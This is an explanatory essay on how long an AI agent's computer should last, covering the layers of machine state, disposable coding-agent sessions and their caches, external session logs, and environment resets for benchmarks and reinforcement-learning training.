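# Disposable sessions or a lasting computer: how long an AI agent's machine should live

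## What an agent's computer holds, and what it means to wipe or keep it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and choosing again until it finishes the task. The program that calls the model, passes its actions to tools and returns the results is called the harness. Many of those tools need a computer, whether to run code the agent writes or to give it a desktop with a browser and a disk. Whoever sets up the agent has to decide how long that computer should last. An ephemeral session is a machine that the harness creates for a single task and destroys afterwards. A persistent computer keeps its files, logins and installed programs from one task to the next, for weeks or months. Many real systems fall in between, keeping some things and destroying others.

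An AI agent might prepare the monthly accounts of a small firm. In the first days of each month, it logs in to the firm's bank through a browser, downloads the statement and collects supplier invoices from a shared mailbox. It then matches payments to invoices with a short script, posts the entries to an online bookkeeping service and emails a summary to the owner. The job takes perhaps an hour, and the agent is then idle for four weeks.

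The assistant's computer is usually a virtual machine (VM) or a container rather than a physical machine of its own. A VM is a simulated computer with its own operating system that shares hardware with others, and a microVM is a small VM that starts in about a second or less. A container is an isolated set of processes and files that shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host. Containers are lighter than VMs but less strongly isolated. Engineers call any of these a sandbox when it is used to confine what runs inside. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trains and tests its agents, where one server can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. The platform uses containers for most software work and microVMs where security matters more.

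### The layers of state

State is everything a task can leave behind, and it comes in layers. A wipe destroys the machine and makes a new one, which affects the layers differently. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, similarly divides "persistence" into memory, learned procedures, a changed environment and the continuing authority to act, any of which an agent can have without the others.

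The **base image**, at the bottom, is the fixed starting disk for every fresh machine. For the accounts assistant, it might hold Linux, a browser and the Python programming language. A wipe returns the machine to this image. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains one common way to build this, which keeps the image in a read-only layer and sends every later change to a writable layer on top. Deleting the writable layer restores the original disk, including any flaws in the image.

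The computer also holds **installed software**. Suppose the assistant installs a text-recognition program in March so that it can read scanned invoices. A wipe removes the program, and the assistant must install it again in April unless somebody has added it to the base image or taken a snapshot. A snapshot is a saved copy of the machine's disk, and sometimes its memory, from which an operator can restore or duplicate the machine.

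**Working files** are the bank statement, the matching script and the half-finished spreadsheet. A wipe deletes them too, but not any copies that the agent or the harness has sent elsewhere.

**Running programs and their memory** are the most fragile layer, because an ordinary restart erases them. The spreadsheet may have unsaved changes, and the script may hold a list of matched payments that it has not yet written to disk. Dong and colleagues point out that if an operator restores only the files, a program still running will hold in memory the contents of files that no longer exist on disk. If the operator restores only the memory, the program resumes with files that have since changed. Many common methods save only memory or only files. Copies made with Git, the version-control tool, preserve files but not running programs, so a buyer can't tell from the word "snapshot" alone what will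 be restored.

**Browser logins** are usually stored on the disk as well. After a login, a bank's website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that replaces the password on later visits. A wipe deletes the browser's copy, but the bank may keep accepting the session until it expires or somebody ends it. Some designs keep credentials off the machine. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosted agent service, which keeps access tokens for outside tools in a vault. A separate proxy fetches the tokens when the agent calls a tool, so wiping the sandbox doesn't affect that access.

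The computer may also hold **the agent's own notes**, such as that one supplier bills in euros or that the owner wants the summary by the fifth. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), which tests what personal agents carry from one conversation to another, sorts saved notes into a user profile, a memory file and reusable skills, meaning procedures or scripts that the agent wrote for itself. In its experiments, the second conversation never receives the transcript of the first, so a claim can carry over only through a saved file. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found five that keep nothing between tasks and five command-line tools that keep anything from learned rules to a database of whole sessions. Wiping the machine deletes notes on its disk but not those in outside storage. The same holds for the record of the agent's actions and their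 results, which many designers deliberately store outside the machine as a session log.

The last layer, **external effects**, consists of changes the agent has made outside the machine, such as the posted entries and the emailed summary. A wipe removes none of them, and it can leave the machine's files inconsistent with the outside systems. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. Undoing only the report leaves the database with changes for which no report exists.

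### How long the machine runs, and how long its state lasts

A machine can be "long-lived" in two senses. Its running time is how long it occupies a processor and memory. The lifetime of its state is how long a later task can still pick up what an earlier one left. Computing costs depend mostly on running time, while continuity and the build-up of errors depend on the lifetime of the state. Each can be short or long, which gives four possible arrangements for the accounts assistant.

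| | State ends with the task | State carries over to the next task |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine runs only while there is work** | A new machine each month, deleted once the summary has gone out | A machine that works for an hour, sleeps for a week and wakes intact to handle a late invoice |
| **Machine stays on** | A shared machine that does one firm's books after another and clears its working folder in between | A machine that runs all month and files each invoice as it arrives |

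The top left is the standard ephemeral session. In the usual pattern, as Guo and colleagues describe it, the harness starts a container from an image, runs the agent's commands in it and removes it when the task ends.

The bottom left, where the machine is long-lived but its state is not, is easy to overlook because people may assume a lasting machine keeps its state. DeepSeek's platform keeps containers ready for short jobs such as compiling a piece of code. It cleans up a container after each job and reuses it for another, which avoids creating a new one each time. Huang and colleagues call this cleaning "best-effort", and it is less reliable than destroying the container because something from an earlier job may remain.

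There is more than one way to build the top right. The simplest is to suspend a machine and resume it later. In *Code And Let Live*, from the hosting company Fly.io, the author installs a video program, leaves, and returns days later to find it still there, although the machine had gone to sleep in the meantime. This shows that the disk survived, but it doesn't cover programs that were running at the time. What "wakes intact" means therefore depends on what was saved. If the operator saved both disk and memory, the accounts machine can wake with its spreadsheet open at the same row. If only the disk persists, the last saved version is there but the unsaved changes are gone.

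An operator can also save the state worth keeping, discard the machine, and rebuild it later. *TenonAgent* (2026), a system for running more agents than fit in a server's memory at once, sets out the conditions for doing this safely between two actions. The controller, which is outside the sandbox, must hold the conversation and the progress of the work. Each action must run as a fresh process, and that process and any others it started must have ended. Files that later actions need must be in designated directories, so that everything else can come from the base image. If the task needs something like a background server, the controller keeps the sandbox.

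For the bottom right, the same Fly.io author reports that he has run a home-made application for managing his children's devices on one machine for a month and doesn't plan to stop. Even this example isn't a pure case, because Fly.io's machines go idle when nobody is using them.

### Pets, cattle, snowflakes and phoenixes

System administrators were arguing about disposable machines well before AI agents ran on them. Their best-known analogy divides servers into pets and cattle. *The History of Pets vs Cattle* traces it to a presentation by Bill Baker on scaling databases. The essay's author adapted the analogy around 2011 or 2012 to explain cloud computing. A pet is an indispensable server, such as "Bob the mail server", and everyone rushes to fix it when it fails. Cattle are numbered servers, such as www001 to www100, and the operator replaces any that fail.

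Martin Fowler's *Snowflake Servers* (2012) explains how a server becomes one of a kind without anyone intending it, as administrators patch it, adjust settings and click through configuration screens. The server is then hard to reproduce, and even harder to change, because nobody knows which settings matter. A disk image makes it somewhat easier to reproduce, but also preserves the mistakes. Fowler recommends writing the server's whole configuration as a recipe that a person can read and a program can apply. A companion piece, *Phoenix Server* (2012), adds that operators should regularly destroy and rebuild their servers.

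The burning is meant to prevent configuration drift, which *Phoenix Server* defines as unrecorded ad hoc changes to a system's configuration. *Snowflakes as code* notes that the term once meant differences among servers and now tends to mean a gap between the written code and what is deployed. For an agent's computer, it is useful to define drift broadly, as a machine's gradual divergence from any recipe that could rebuild it. Suppose that over six months the accounts assistant upgrades a library, edits a settings file to get past a problem with date formats, and schedules a nightly download. The accounts still come out right, but if the disk then fails, nobody can rebuild the machine because nobody recorded those changes.

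Tools that reapply a recipe to a running server correct only the settings that the recipe covers. Rebuilding the server resets the rest too, and the next step is never to modify a running server at all. O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits the name for this practice to Chad Fowler's post *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (2013). The post describes a developer's dread of old servers, with their emergency edits and scheduled jobs that only one person understands. His team had begun to build a new server for every upgrade and throw the old one away. *Immutable Server* (2013) applies the same rule but cautions that the data on a disposable server often needs to be kept. It recommends sending logs elsewhere, using an outside database, or keeping files on a storage volume that can move from the old server to the new one.

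### Why web servers became replaceable, and what agents do differently

One reason for large websites to treat servers as replaceable "cattle" was the number they had to maintain. In *Too Big NOT to Fail* (2017), Helland, Weaver and Harris assume that one server in five fails every year. At that rate, a fleet of 50,000 would lose about 27 a day, and at their typical figure of 100 servers per operator, it would take 500 people to look after. They advise buying identical servers, automating their management, and shutting down a failing server rather than trying to repair it.

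This works because most web servers are stateless. A stateless server accepts a request, reads or writes data on other machines, returns a result and keeps nothing that needs to be saved. The data is stored on dedicated servers, which keep several copies of it. If a stateless server fails partway through a request, another server repeats it, so repeating a request must be harmless, a property engineers call idempotence.

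An agent's task may run to hundreds of steps, and the later steps depend on the files edited, packages installed and services started in earlier ones. Repeating the task from the beginning can also do harm. A language model may choose different actions the second time, and an accounts assistant that starts again after posting half the entries may post them twice. Ad hoc changes to a web server are a lapse from procedure, but installing missing software and writing scripts are part of an agent's job, so some drift is normal.

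Fly.io concludes from these differences that agents need ordinary computers with durable disks. In *Code And Let Live*, it complains that developers rebuild the same environment for every task and set up outside databases only because an agent cannot rely on its files being kept. The company sells such computers, as it acknowledges in the post. It also guesses that 99% of agent runs in sandboxes need less than 15 minutes. If that is right, most of the benefit of a lasting machine comes between tasks rather than within one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* that a persistent workspace, together with reusable skills, lets an agent progress from single answers to continuing work.

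Persistent state need not make the machine a pet, however. *The History of Pets vs Cattle* says the analogy is about whether a server is disposable, not whether it stores data. Some databases are cattle because they keep copies on many servers and continue running when one fails. Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement for agents. Its first design put the harness, the session record and the sandbox in one container, so the session was lost when the container failed. Engineers could hardly investigate a stuck container because it often held a user's data. After Anthropic moved the harness and the session record outside, the harness could treat a container failure as a failed tool call and start another container from a standard recipe. Anything held only in the dead container's memory or on its disk was still lost, unless the recipe or an outside copy could supply it.

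Choosing how long to keep each layer of the machine is therefore a tradeoff. Wiping the machine between tasks gives each one a known starting point and confines a mistake to one machine and one task, except for anything that has already left the machine. It also discards installed tools, half-finished work and local notes that would have made the next task quicker. Keeping the machine lets the agent continue from where it stopped, but it also preserves earlier errors, open logins and unrecorded changes.

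## Giving every task a fresh machine

Coding agents have the best-documented disposable sessions. A programmer describes a change, and the provider starts a machine in its data centre, copies the project onto it, lets the agent work there and sends back the result. The project is normally stored on a hosting site such as GitHub, in a repository, which is a folder whose full history Git records. The agent's machine holds only a copy, so the provider can destroy the machine without losing the project.

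Anthropic runs such sessions for its coding agent Claude Code, first calling them Claude Code on the web and more recently "cloud sessions". OpenAI's equivalent is Codex cloud, and the French company Mistral has Vibe Code. All three handle a task in roughly the same steps. They differ mainly in how much preparation they save for the next task and how long they keep a machine that is waiting for the user.

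### From base image to deletion

Each session starts from a base image that the provider maintains. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* (November 2026) describes a new VM for every Claude Code session, running Ubuntu Linux with about 16 GB of memory, 30 GB of disk, and common programming languages and two database programs already installed. Codex instead runs in a container, from an image called "universal". OpenAI's *Cloud environments* (June 2026) explains that users can fix the versions of Python and other languages so that they don't change between tasks. Mistral's Vibe Code has no such setting yet. Mistral updates its image from time to time, and according to its *Sandbox environment* (December 2026), the exact versions of the tools can change when it does. Two fresh machines made a month apart may therefore differ.

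Few projects run on the base image alone. In Claude Code and Codex, the user can write a setup script, a list of commands that installs whatever else the project needs before the agent starts. Codex can also install the libraries of many common projects without a script. In Codex, the setup script has internet access but by default the agent does not, so the agent can't download anything the script left out. Vibe Code has no setup script, and its agent installs missing tools as it works.

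Setup can take longer than the task itself, so some providers copy the machine's disk once setup has finished and start later sessions from that copy, called an environment cache. Anthropic makes the copy during the first session in an environment, its name for a saved combination of setup script, network rules and other settings. Later sessions skip the script. The copy contains only files, so if the script installed and started a database, the next session has the database on disk, but the agent must start it again. Cursor, another maker of coding agents, prepares its equivalent, called a Build, in the background. According to Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup*, agents then start on a ready machine.

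The provider also has to put the project on the machine. Claude Code normally makes a new copy of the repository from GitHub, so the agent doesn't see changes that exist only on the programmer's laptop. A cached Codex container already has a copy from setup. Before a new task, Codex switches that copy to the branch the user chose (a branch is a separate line of changes within the repository). The installed libraries may by then be too old for the code, so OpenAI supports an optional maintenance script, which runs whenever Codex resumes a cached container and can update them.

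While the agent works, time limits apply to single commands as well as to whole sessions. Claude Code waits two minutes for a command by default, or up to ten if the agent asks, and then moves most commands to the background, where they can run for another 30 minutes. Users can lengthen these times. Mistral's *Teleport from CLI to web* gives a limit of 30 seconds for a command and 24 hours for a session.

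When the agent finishes, its result has to leave the machine. Codex shows the user an answer and a list of the changed lines, and the user can then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the project. Vibe Code pushes a branch to GitHub and opens the pull request itself. Mistral states that the branch or pull request is the lasting output and that it deletes everything else on the sandbox's disk. This suits programming because the project already has a repository. The accounts assistant has none, so although its entries go directly to the bookkeeping service, somebody would have to arrange another place to keep the matching script and the half-finished spreadsheet.

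Mistral deletes the sandbox when the session ends. Anthropic first pauses the VM after a few minutes without activity, keeping its files, and wakes the same VM when the user sends another message. Later it reclaims the VM, but it says only that this happens after "a period of inactivity", so users can't predict when. If they reopen the session after that, they get a new VM with the old conversation, but lose any commands that were still running and any tasks the agent had scheduled within the session. Anthropic doesn't list edited files among the things it restores, so it is safest to assume that changes the agent hasn't pushed are lost with the VM.

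The new VM may not match the old one, either. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, resuming a session in July 2026 never reran the setup script. By November, a session would pick up any changes to the script if Anthropic had reclaimed and rebuilt its VM. A user who returns after a long break may therefore continue an old conversation on different software.

| | Claude Code on the web | Codex cloud | Vibe Code |
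|---|---|---|---|
| **Preparation saved for later tasks** | Disk after setup, for roughly seven days | Container after setup, for up to 12 hours | None |
| **Limit on setup time for caching** | Roughly five minutes | None stated | Not applicable |
| **While waiting for the user** | VM pauses after a few minutes; Anthropic reclaims it later, at no stated time | Follow-ups can use the cached container for up to 12 hours | Session ends after three hours |
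| **What outlasts the machine** | Pushed branches and the conversation | The answer, the list of changes and any pull request | Pushed branches and pull requests |

Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a sandbox that lasts seven days from the most recent interaction. An agent that somebody uses each week would never lose its machine, but the accounts assistant, which is idle for four weeks at a time, would lose its machine every month.

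### What a "fresh" session inherits

A session that starts from a cache contains everything that setup wrote to the disk, perhaps days earlier. Suppose a setup script downloads the newest version of a library on Monday morning, and the maintainers withdraw that version at noon because it contains malicious code. A Claude Code environment keeps the bad version until somebody changes the setup script or the permitted network hosts, or the cache expires after roughly seven days. Destroying each machine after its task doesn't remove the bad version, because the next machine starts from the same snapshot. At 20 sessions a day, up to 140 could run with the bad library. With a 12-hour cache, the number would be closer to 20.

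For Business and Enterprise customers, OpenAI shares one cache among all users who have access to an environment. A faulty setup therefore reaches the whole team, and when one member resets the cache, the others lose it too.

Replacing the cache more often can also add risk, because each rebuild downloads the libraries again and may pick up a bad release if the script asks for the newest versions. A team still using Sunday's cache would have avoided Monday's bad library. Pinning versions removes much of this risk, but the team then misses security fixes until somebody updates the pinned versions.

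The effects of a failed installation can last as long as those of a bad one. Anthropic advises users to let the script continue when a non-essential installation fails, because a brief network fault could otherwise stop the session from starting. But the script then finishes normally, so under the documented rules Anthropic snapshots the disk without the tool. Every session until the next rebuild will lack the tool, even if the network recovers a minute later.

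Users can force a rebuild. Codex has a button for resetting the cache and also discards the cache automatically when someone changes the setup script, maintenance script, environment variables (named settings that programs read) or secrets. Anthropic documents no such button, but changing the setup script triggers a rebuild, so adding a comment to the script should be enough. Changing an environment variable won't trigger a rebuild, because Anthropic runs the setup script before it sets the variables.

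The cache doesn't accumulate the agent's mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI both save the disk after setup and before the agent begins, so a careless edit or a bad download during one task doesn't enter the copy that later tasks use. Anthropic states that packages the agent installs during a session don't carry over to other sessions. But Cursor users can let the agent install the dependencies, check the environment and create the first Build, and then the agent's choices during setup do persist.

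### What setup costs over a day

An undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, describes a heavy setup for an application written in the programming language Elixir. The setup often takes 13 minutes or longer. It installs the language, downloads the libraries and builds a table that a code-checking tool needs. Building the table alone can take five to ten minutes.

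Suppose a team sends 20 tasks a day to this project. Without a cache, the machines spend 20 × 13 = 260 minutes a day on setup. Fly.io complains of this kind of repeated work in its case for durable machines. With a 12-hour cache, if all the tasks start between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., only the first needs the full setup, and the total falls to 13 minutes. Running a one-minute maintenance script for each of the other 19 tasks would raise it to 32 minutes. If the tasks arrive evenly around the clock, the team needs two full setups a day, which take 26 minutes, or 44 with maintenance.

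These figures measure machine time, which may be very different from the delay a person notices. A programmer who launches all 20 tasks together without a cache waits 13 minutes for setup, not 260. A cache may not help with that first batch, since no finished copy exists when the tasks start. A 12-hour cache also doesn't help a team that sends one task every morning, because it expires before the next day's task.

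Claude Code's cache lasts 14 times as long, but it would save this team no time. Anthropic keeps the snapshot only if setup finishes within roughly five minutes, so a 13-minute script runs again in every new session and the total stays at 260 minutes. Running independent installations in parallel might shorten the setup. The team could also move the slow step, building the table, into a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs at the start of every session. If the table takes ten of the 13 minutes, the other three fit within the limit and Anthropic can cache their results. Building the table would still take 200 minutes a day, although the agent could do other work in the meantime. A ten-minute build would also use all of a hook's default time limit of 600 seconds.

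In Vibe Code, the agent would have to install the language and build the table in every session. A five-minute build is ten times the time limit for a single command, so the agent would need a way to split the build or run it in the background.

Caching doesn't always save as much time as expected. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that caching containers cut the median completion time for new tasks and follow-ups by 90%. But the Elixir programmer says changes of a few lines still took 15 minutes with the new Codex cache, and asks what exactly it stores.

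The two reports needn't contradict each other. A 15-minute task with 13 minutes of setup would take two minutes if the cache worked perfectly, or 87% less time. When Codex launched in May 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* put a typical task at one to 30 minutes, so setup could easily have taken most of the time. But caching can't save 90% on a task that needs two minutes of setup and an hour of work. OpenAI gives the percentage without the underlying times, and one forum complaint can't show how often the cache fails.

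### Moving the record out of the machine

A provider can discard a machine safely only if nothing irreplaceable is on it. Managed Agents, the hosted service that Anthropic described in April 2026, at first kept everything in one container. Sessions were lost as a result, and Anthropic had difficulty finding faults because its engineers could observe a running session only through a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside their own private networks also had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves, because the harness was designed on the assumption that everything it needed was beside it.

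In the new design, the harness calls the container like any other tool, sending the name of an action and an input and receiving text in return. The harness adds each event to the session log, which is kept in separate storage, as the work proceeds.

Suppose the container fails at the 40th step of a task. The harness passes the error to the model, which decides whether to try again in a new container. The log still holds the first 39 steps, so the model can see what it did, but the agent has to redo any edits it hadn't pushed or saved elsewhere.

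The harness is replaceable as well. After a crash, a new harness starts with the session's identifier, fetches the log and continues from the last event. But if the crash comes after a command has run and before the harness has recorded the result, the new harness can't determine from the log alone whether the command took effect.

The change also made sessions start faster. Anthropic measures this by time to first token, the wait between a session accepting work and producing the first piece of the model's response. The model can now begin at once, whereas every session used to wait for a container to start and copy the repository, even if the agent never used the container. Anthropic reports that the median wait fell by roughly 60%, and that the 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest one in 20 sessions exceed, fell by over 90%.

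This improvement came from starting containers only when an agent needs them, not from wiping them. An agent with a persistent computer could benefit in the same way if its harness ran elsewhere and didn't wait for the computer to wake. The first token arrives earlier, but the whole task doesn't necessarily finish 60% sooner, because an agent that needs the container must still wait until it is ready. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) describes the container starting while the model begins reasoning, which would hide some or all of that wait. Both accounts come from the company that sells the service, and neither gives the times in seconds, so the median user may have gained half a second or half a minute.

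OpenAI makes a similar division in its Agents API, which lets other companies' software use Codex. According to Cloudflare, which can supply the containers, OpenAI manages the sessions and their recovery while the customer provides the machine. Cloudflare's sample program keeps one container per session and shuts it down when it is idle.

Managed Agents gives each session a fresh Linux container, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* (November 2026), and sessions don't share files even when they use the same environment. But when a session goes idle, Anthropic saves a checkpoint of its container so that the agent can continue later. Anthropic doesn't keep old versions of an environment's settings, so it advises customers who change them often to keep their own record so they can tell which configuration a past session used.

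Keeping the log outside the machine reduces privacy. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* calls the service "stateful by design", because Anthropic stores the conversation, the state of the sandbox and the outputs on its own servers. Customers therefore can't combine it with Anthropic's zero-data-retention option or use it under the agreements that American health-privacy law requires. These records remain after the container is destroyed, and the transcript stays until the customer deletes it.

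### How disposable sessions go wrong

Users can lose work by taking too long to reply. According to Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle*, a session can wait three hours for an answer. If the agent asks a question at five in the afternoon and the user replies the next morning, the sandbox is gone, along with every change the agent hadn't pushed to GitHub. The user can't resume the session and has to start a new one, as described in Mistral's *Sessions*. Free users get two sessions a day, so the new one uses half their daily allowance.

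A Claude Code session can expire while it waits for the user to approve certain actions, because Anthropic counts that time as inactivity. If work has been lost, the conversation will describe changes that the branch doesn't contain. Claude Code's list of changes isn't a reliable way to check beforehand what could be lost. Before the first push, the list includes the agent's direct edits but omits changes made by commands it ran, such as a program that reformats code. After a push, it omits anything newer. It is safer to ask the agent to commit and push its work before a break.

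Stale dependencies are harder to recognise, since the session starts normally and then fails on code that works elsewhere. The error comes back in each new session until somebody rebuilds the cache or updates the libraries. Even a script meant to keep the libraries current can cause this. Anthropic's example installation hook saves time by skipping the installation if three specific files haven't changed. If the project also takes settings from a fourth file, a change to that file won't trigger an installation, and the session will keep the old packages.

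Exceeding a time limit doesn't always produce an error message. When a Claude Code setup script takes too long to cache, the session can still start and the agent can still work. The only symptom may be that every later session starts as slowly as the first. A missing service is easier to spot, because a program that can't reach its database usually reports a refused connection. This can happen when somebody starts the database in the setup script and expects the cache to keep it running.

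An agent may also come to rely on something it installed halfway through a task. It might find that a test needs an image-conversion program, install it, see the test pass and push the branch. The program is then missing in the next session or on a colleague's computer. The fix is to add it to the setup script, or to the project's own list of requirements if everyone needs it. A persistent computer would have hidden the omission for as long as the machine lasted. Codex tends to expose it sooner, because by default its agent has no internet access and can't download the program.

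Sometimes the machine itself fails. In *Codex Cloud*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports repeated messages that a session "may be corrupt" and should be replaced with a new one. The old sessions also failed to connect when the user tried to reopen them.

When the cause of an error isn't obvious, a user can run the same task in a new session and, if it still fails, rebuild the cache. If the error disappears in the new session, something the agent did in the old one probably caused it. If it disappears only after the rebuild, the cache is the likely source. If it remains after both, the fault is probably in the setup script, the base image or the project. The test is less reliable when the setup script fetches the newest version of every library, because a rebuild then changes the software as well as clearing the cache.

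## Resetting machines for tests and training

Repeating a task in a new session helps a user find a fault because it starts from a known state. Researchers who compare agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules, also need each task to start from a known state. Otherwise, the score depends partly on what earlier tasks left on the machine.

### How one task changes the next

Suppose a benchmark for the accounts assistant has two tasks, each with a ten-minute limit. In task A, the agent must copy the total from one scanned invoice. In task B, it must check five scanned invoices. Both tasks require a text-recognition program, which the agent takes eight minutes to install. Once the program is installed, A takes one minute and B takes five. If nobody resets the machine between tasks, an agent that starts with A passes both and scores 100%. If it starts with B, it needs 13 minutes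 for that task, runs out of time, and passes only A, so it scores 50%.

Leftovers can also make a task fail. If the agent switches the spreadsheet program to decimal commas during A, a script in B may read 1,250 euros as 1.25. Testing every agent in the same order doesn't solve the problem, because each agent leaves different things behind. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlphaDiana* that when a task is repeated, a later attempt may find the solution that an earlier one saved.

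### Restoring the desktop and everything around it

OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark for agents that operate a desktop, originally returned a VM to a saved snapshot before each task, then set up the files and programs the task needed. Each of its 369 tasks specifies a starting state and has its own program for checking the final state, according to *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has longer tasks than its predecessor. They take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and often involve email, banking or team chat. Restoring the desktop doesn't reset the websites where half the work happens, so the researchers built 31 self-hosted sites. Before a task, a setup program writes the site's starting data and launches the site. A cookie identifies each user, so several agents can work on one site without seeing each other's changes, and a reset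 can clear a user's data and uploaded files together.

The starting state usually contains existing data, such as old messages, open browser tabs and account records, with dates and amounts that agree across them. In ten of the 108 tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working, such as a manager's message raising a budget. The benchmark sends these updates itself, so every agent gets them.

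Resetting the machine doesn't make scores comparable if the benchmark has changed between tests. Each release of *OSWorld 2.0* therefore has a manifest that fixes the versions of the tasks, websites, code and disk images. Corrections go into a new release, and only scores from the same release are comparable.

Even with these controls, the state that the scoring system records may not match the intended or visible state. An AI model labelled the runs of four agents, with people checking its work, and flagged between 31% and 43% of each agent's runs for this possible mismatch. The label covers faulty resets, expired sessions and missing files without counting them separately, so the share due to resets is unknown.

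Some experiments need to clear one kind of state and keep another. *AlphaDiana*, a measurement system for agents on reasoning tasks, includes this choice in each experiment's configuration. A session manager gives attempts either separate sandboxes or a shared one. Each harness connects to the system through an adapter, which separately controls whether task files are reset and whether the agent's memory is kept. In strict isolation, the whole run stops if a sandbox can't be prepared, which is better than collecting scores from a machine in an unknown condition.

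If each attempt runs on an isolated machine, a tester can retry a crashed attempt from the same start. But if attempts update a shared memory, the crashed one may already have changed what the retry would read. Zhou and colleagues run such attempts one at a time and don't retry them automatically.

### Resetting thousands of times during training

Resets take a lot of resources in reinforcement learning because a model attempts each task many times. Training then makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Yan and colleagues used 16 tasks with eight attempts at each for every update to the model, which required 128 separate environments. Each environment usually runs in its own container, with its own copy of the same web server or desktop programs.

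CUA-Sandbox instead keeps one set of programs running and separates only the data that the agents change. Suppose agents A and B practise on the same online shop. One web server handles both, but each agent has a private "state capsule" containing its database changes, login session and browser profile. When A adds a kettle to its cart, the system attaches A's identity to the request and looks up A's data. As with the writable layer over a base image, A's changes sit on top of a fixed base that both agents share, so B's cart stays empty.

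The system handles each kind of data according to how easy that data is to replace. It keeps databases and user files as private changes to the base. It can rebuild caches and search indexes when that uses fewer resources than copying them, and it creates new temporary connections and displays each time an environment becomes active. The system makes a private copy of anything it can't safely separate, which reduces the savings.

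To reset A, the system stops accepting A's requests and waits for unfinished work to end, so that a delayed save can't write the old cart into the new environment. It then prepares a clean capsule, checks that every part is ready, and switches all of A's connections to it at once. The server keeps running and B continues uninterrupted. If the preparation fails, A stays on its old capsule. In 100 stress tests, switching without these precautions mixed old and new state every time, while the full procedure never did.

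Branching creates a second environment from the current state of the first and stores only what each changes afterwards. Branching a 3.6 GB shop database took 0.05 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds for a full copy. A training program could use branching to try several continuations from the middle of a task.

The expected memory saving follows from a short formula. With N environments, of which Q are active, it is

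(N − 1) × P + (N − Q) × S − C

where P is the memory of the shared programs, S is the private memory that an active environment needs, and C is the overhead of managing them all. If every environment is active, the second term is zero, but the programs still occupy memory once instead of N times.

Yan and colleagues compared their system with Docker, a common container system, on OSWorld and on two benchmarks that use self-hosted websites, WebArena and VisualWebArena. The table below gives results for eight environments running at once, with the Docker figure first in each cell.

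| | Preparation time | Environments finished per second | Memory per environment | Storage added per environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WebArena** | 68.9 → 25.7 s | 0.12 → 0.26 | 2,103 → 464 MiB | 6,757 → 13 MiB |
| **VisualWebArena** | 10.4 → 0.5 s | 0.18 → 1.11 | 1,745 → 190 MiB | 6,504 → 13 MiB |
| **OSWorld** | 20.8 → 5.8 s | 0.29 → 0.90 | 2,654 → 837 MiB | 63 → 29 MiB |

The paper's headline figures, all from VisualWebArena, are 6.2 times the throughput, 9.2 times less memory and 504 times less added storage. An appendix gives smaller gains for what it describes as the same test, including 4.3 times the throughput and 1.7 times less memory. The appendix's throughput matches its batch times only if the batch held two environments rather than eight, so the two sets of figures probably come from different runs. With 16 environments, the throughput gain on this benchmark was 3.5 times.

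The storage figure is also limited because it counts only what each new environment adds. In another test, Yan and colleagues counted all the writable storage for eight environments, which fell by a little over half, from 53 to 23 GiB.

For desktops, a reset was about three times as fast as with Docker. On one of the shop sites it was only 3% faster, because restarting programs had not been the slow part. Faster resets speed up training more when attempts are short. The Docker desktop batch in the table lasted 27.5 seconds, and less than seven seconds of that came after preparation. For a task that takes an agent ten minutes, saving 15 seconds of preparation would shorten the attempt by about 2%. The memory saving would matter more for such a task, because it lets more attempts run at once.

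A cheaper environment is useful only if the software in it still behaves normally. Yan and colleagues checked this by running four models on the three benchmarks in both systems, with the same prompts and scoring. Every model scored higher in CUA-Sandbox on every benchmark, for a total of 12 comparisons. Most gaps were small, but one model rose from 24.4% to 34.4% on OSWorld. If the comparisons were independent and only chance separated the systems, the odds of CUA-Sandbox winning all 12 would be about 1 in 4,000. This suggests that the systems differ in some way that affects scores. One possible reason is that the scoring counts unresolved environment errors as failures, so a system with fewer crashes would do better.

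The training comparison is more reassuring because the two systems produced similar results. One copy of a small model was trained on each system, and both were then tested on the same benchmarks in the same setup. On OSWorld, the copy trained with CUA-Sandbox scored 26.0% and the copy trained with Docker scored 25.5%, up from 15.0% before training. Their scores on the other two benchmarks were equal or almost equal.

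Neither check tests directly for leaks between environments, and the paper calls for tests with a wider range of tasks that change data. A leak would bring back the problem resets are meant to remove, but the leftovers would come from another environment running at the same time.

### What a reset cannot control

Restoring a machine doesn't reset the live websites it uses. A site may change its layout, block automated visitors or show different results based on an account's history, and *OSWorld 2.0* gives these as reasons for hosting its own sites. Most of these sites have new names, such as MailHub for Gmail, so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't end up on the real service. The agents can still search the open web, so that part of the test varies from day to day.

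Remote accounts cause a similar problem, because resetting the machine doesn't undo changes made on outside services. Once the accounts assistant has posted its entries in one trial, the books are already finished when the next trial starts. The tester has to reset the service as well, or use a new account for each trial.

A VM restored in December from a June snapshot has June's files but normally shows December's date. As a result, an invoice due in July is now overdue, saved logins may have expired, and the browser may start updating itself.

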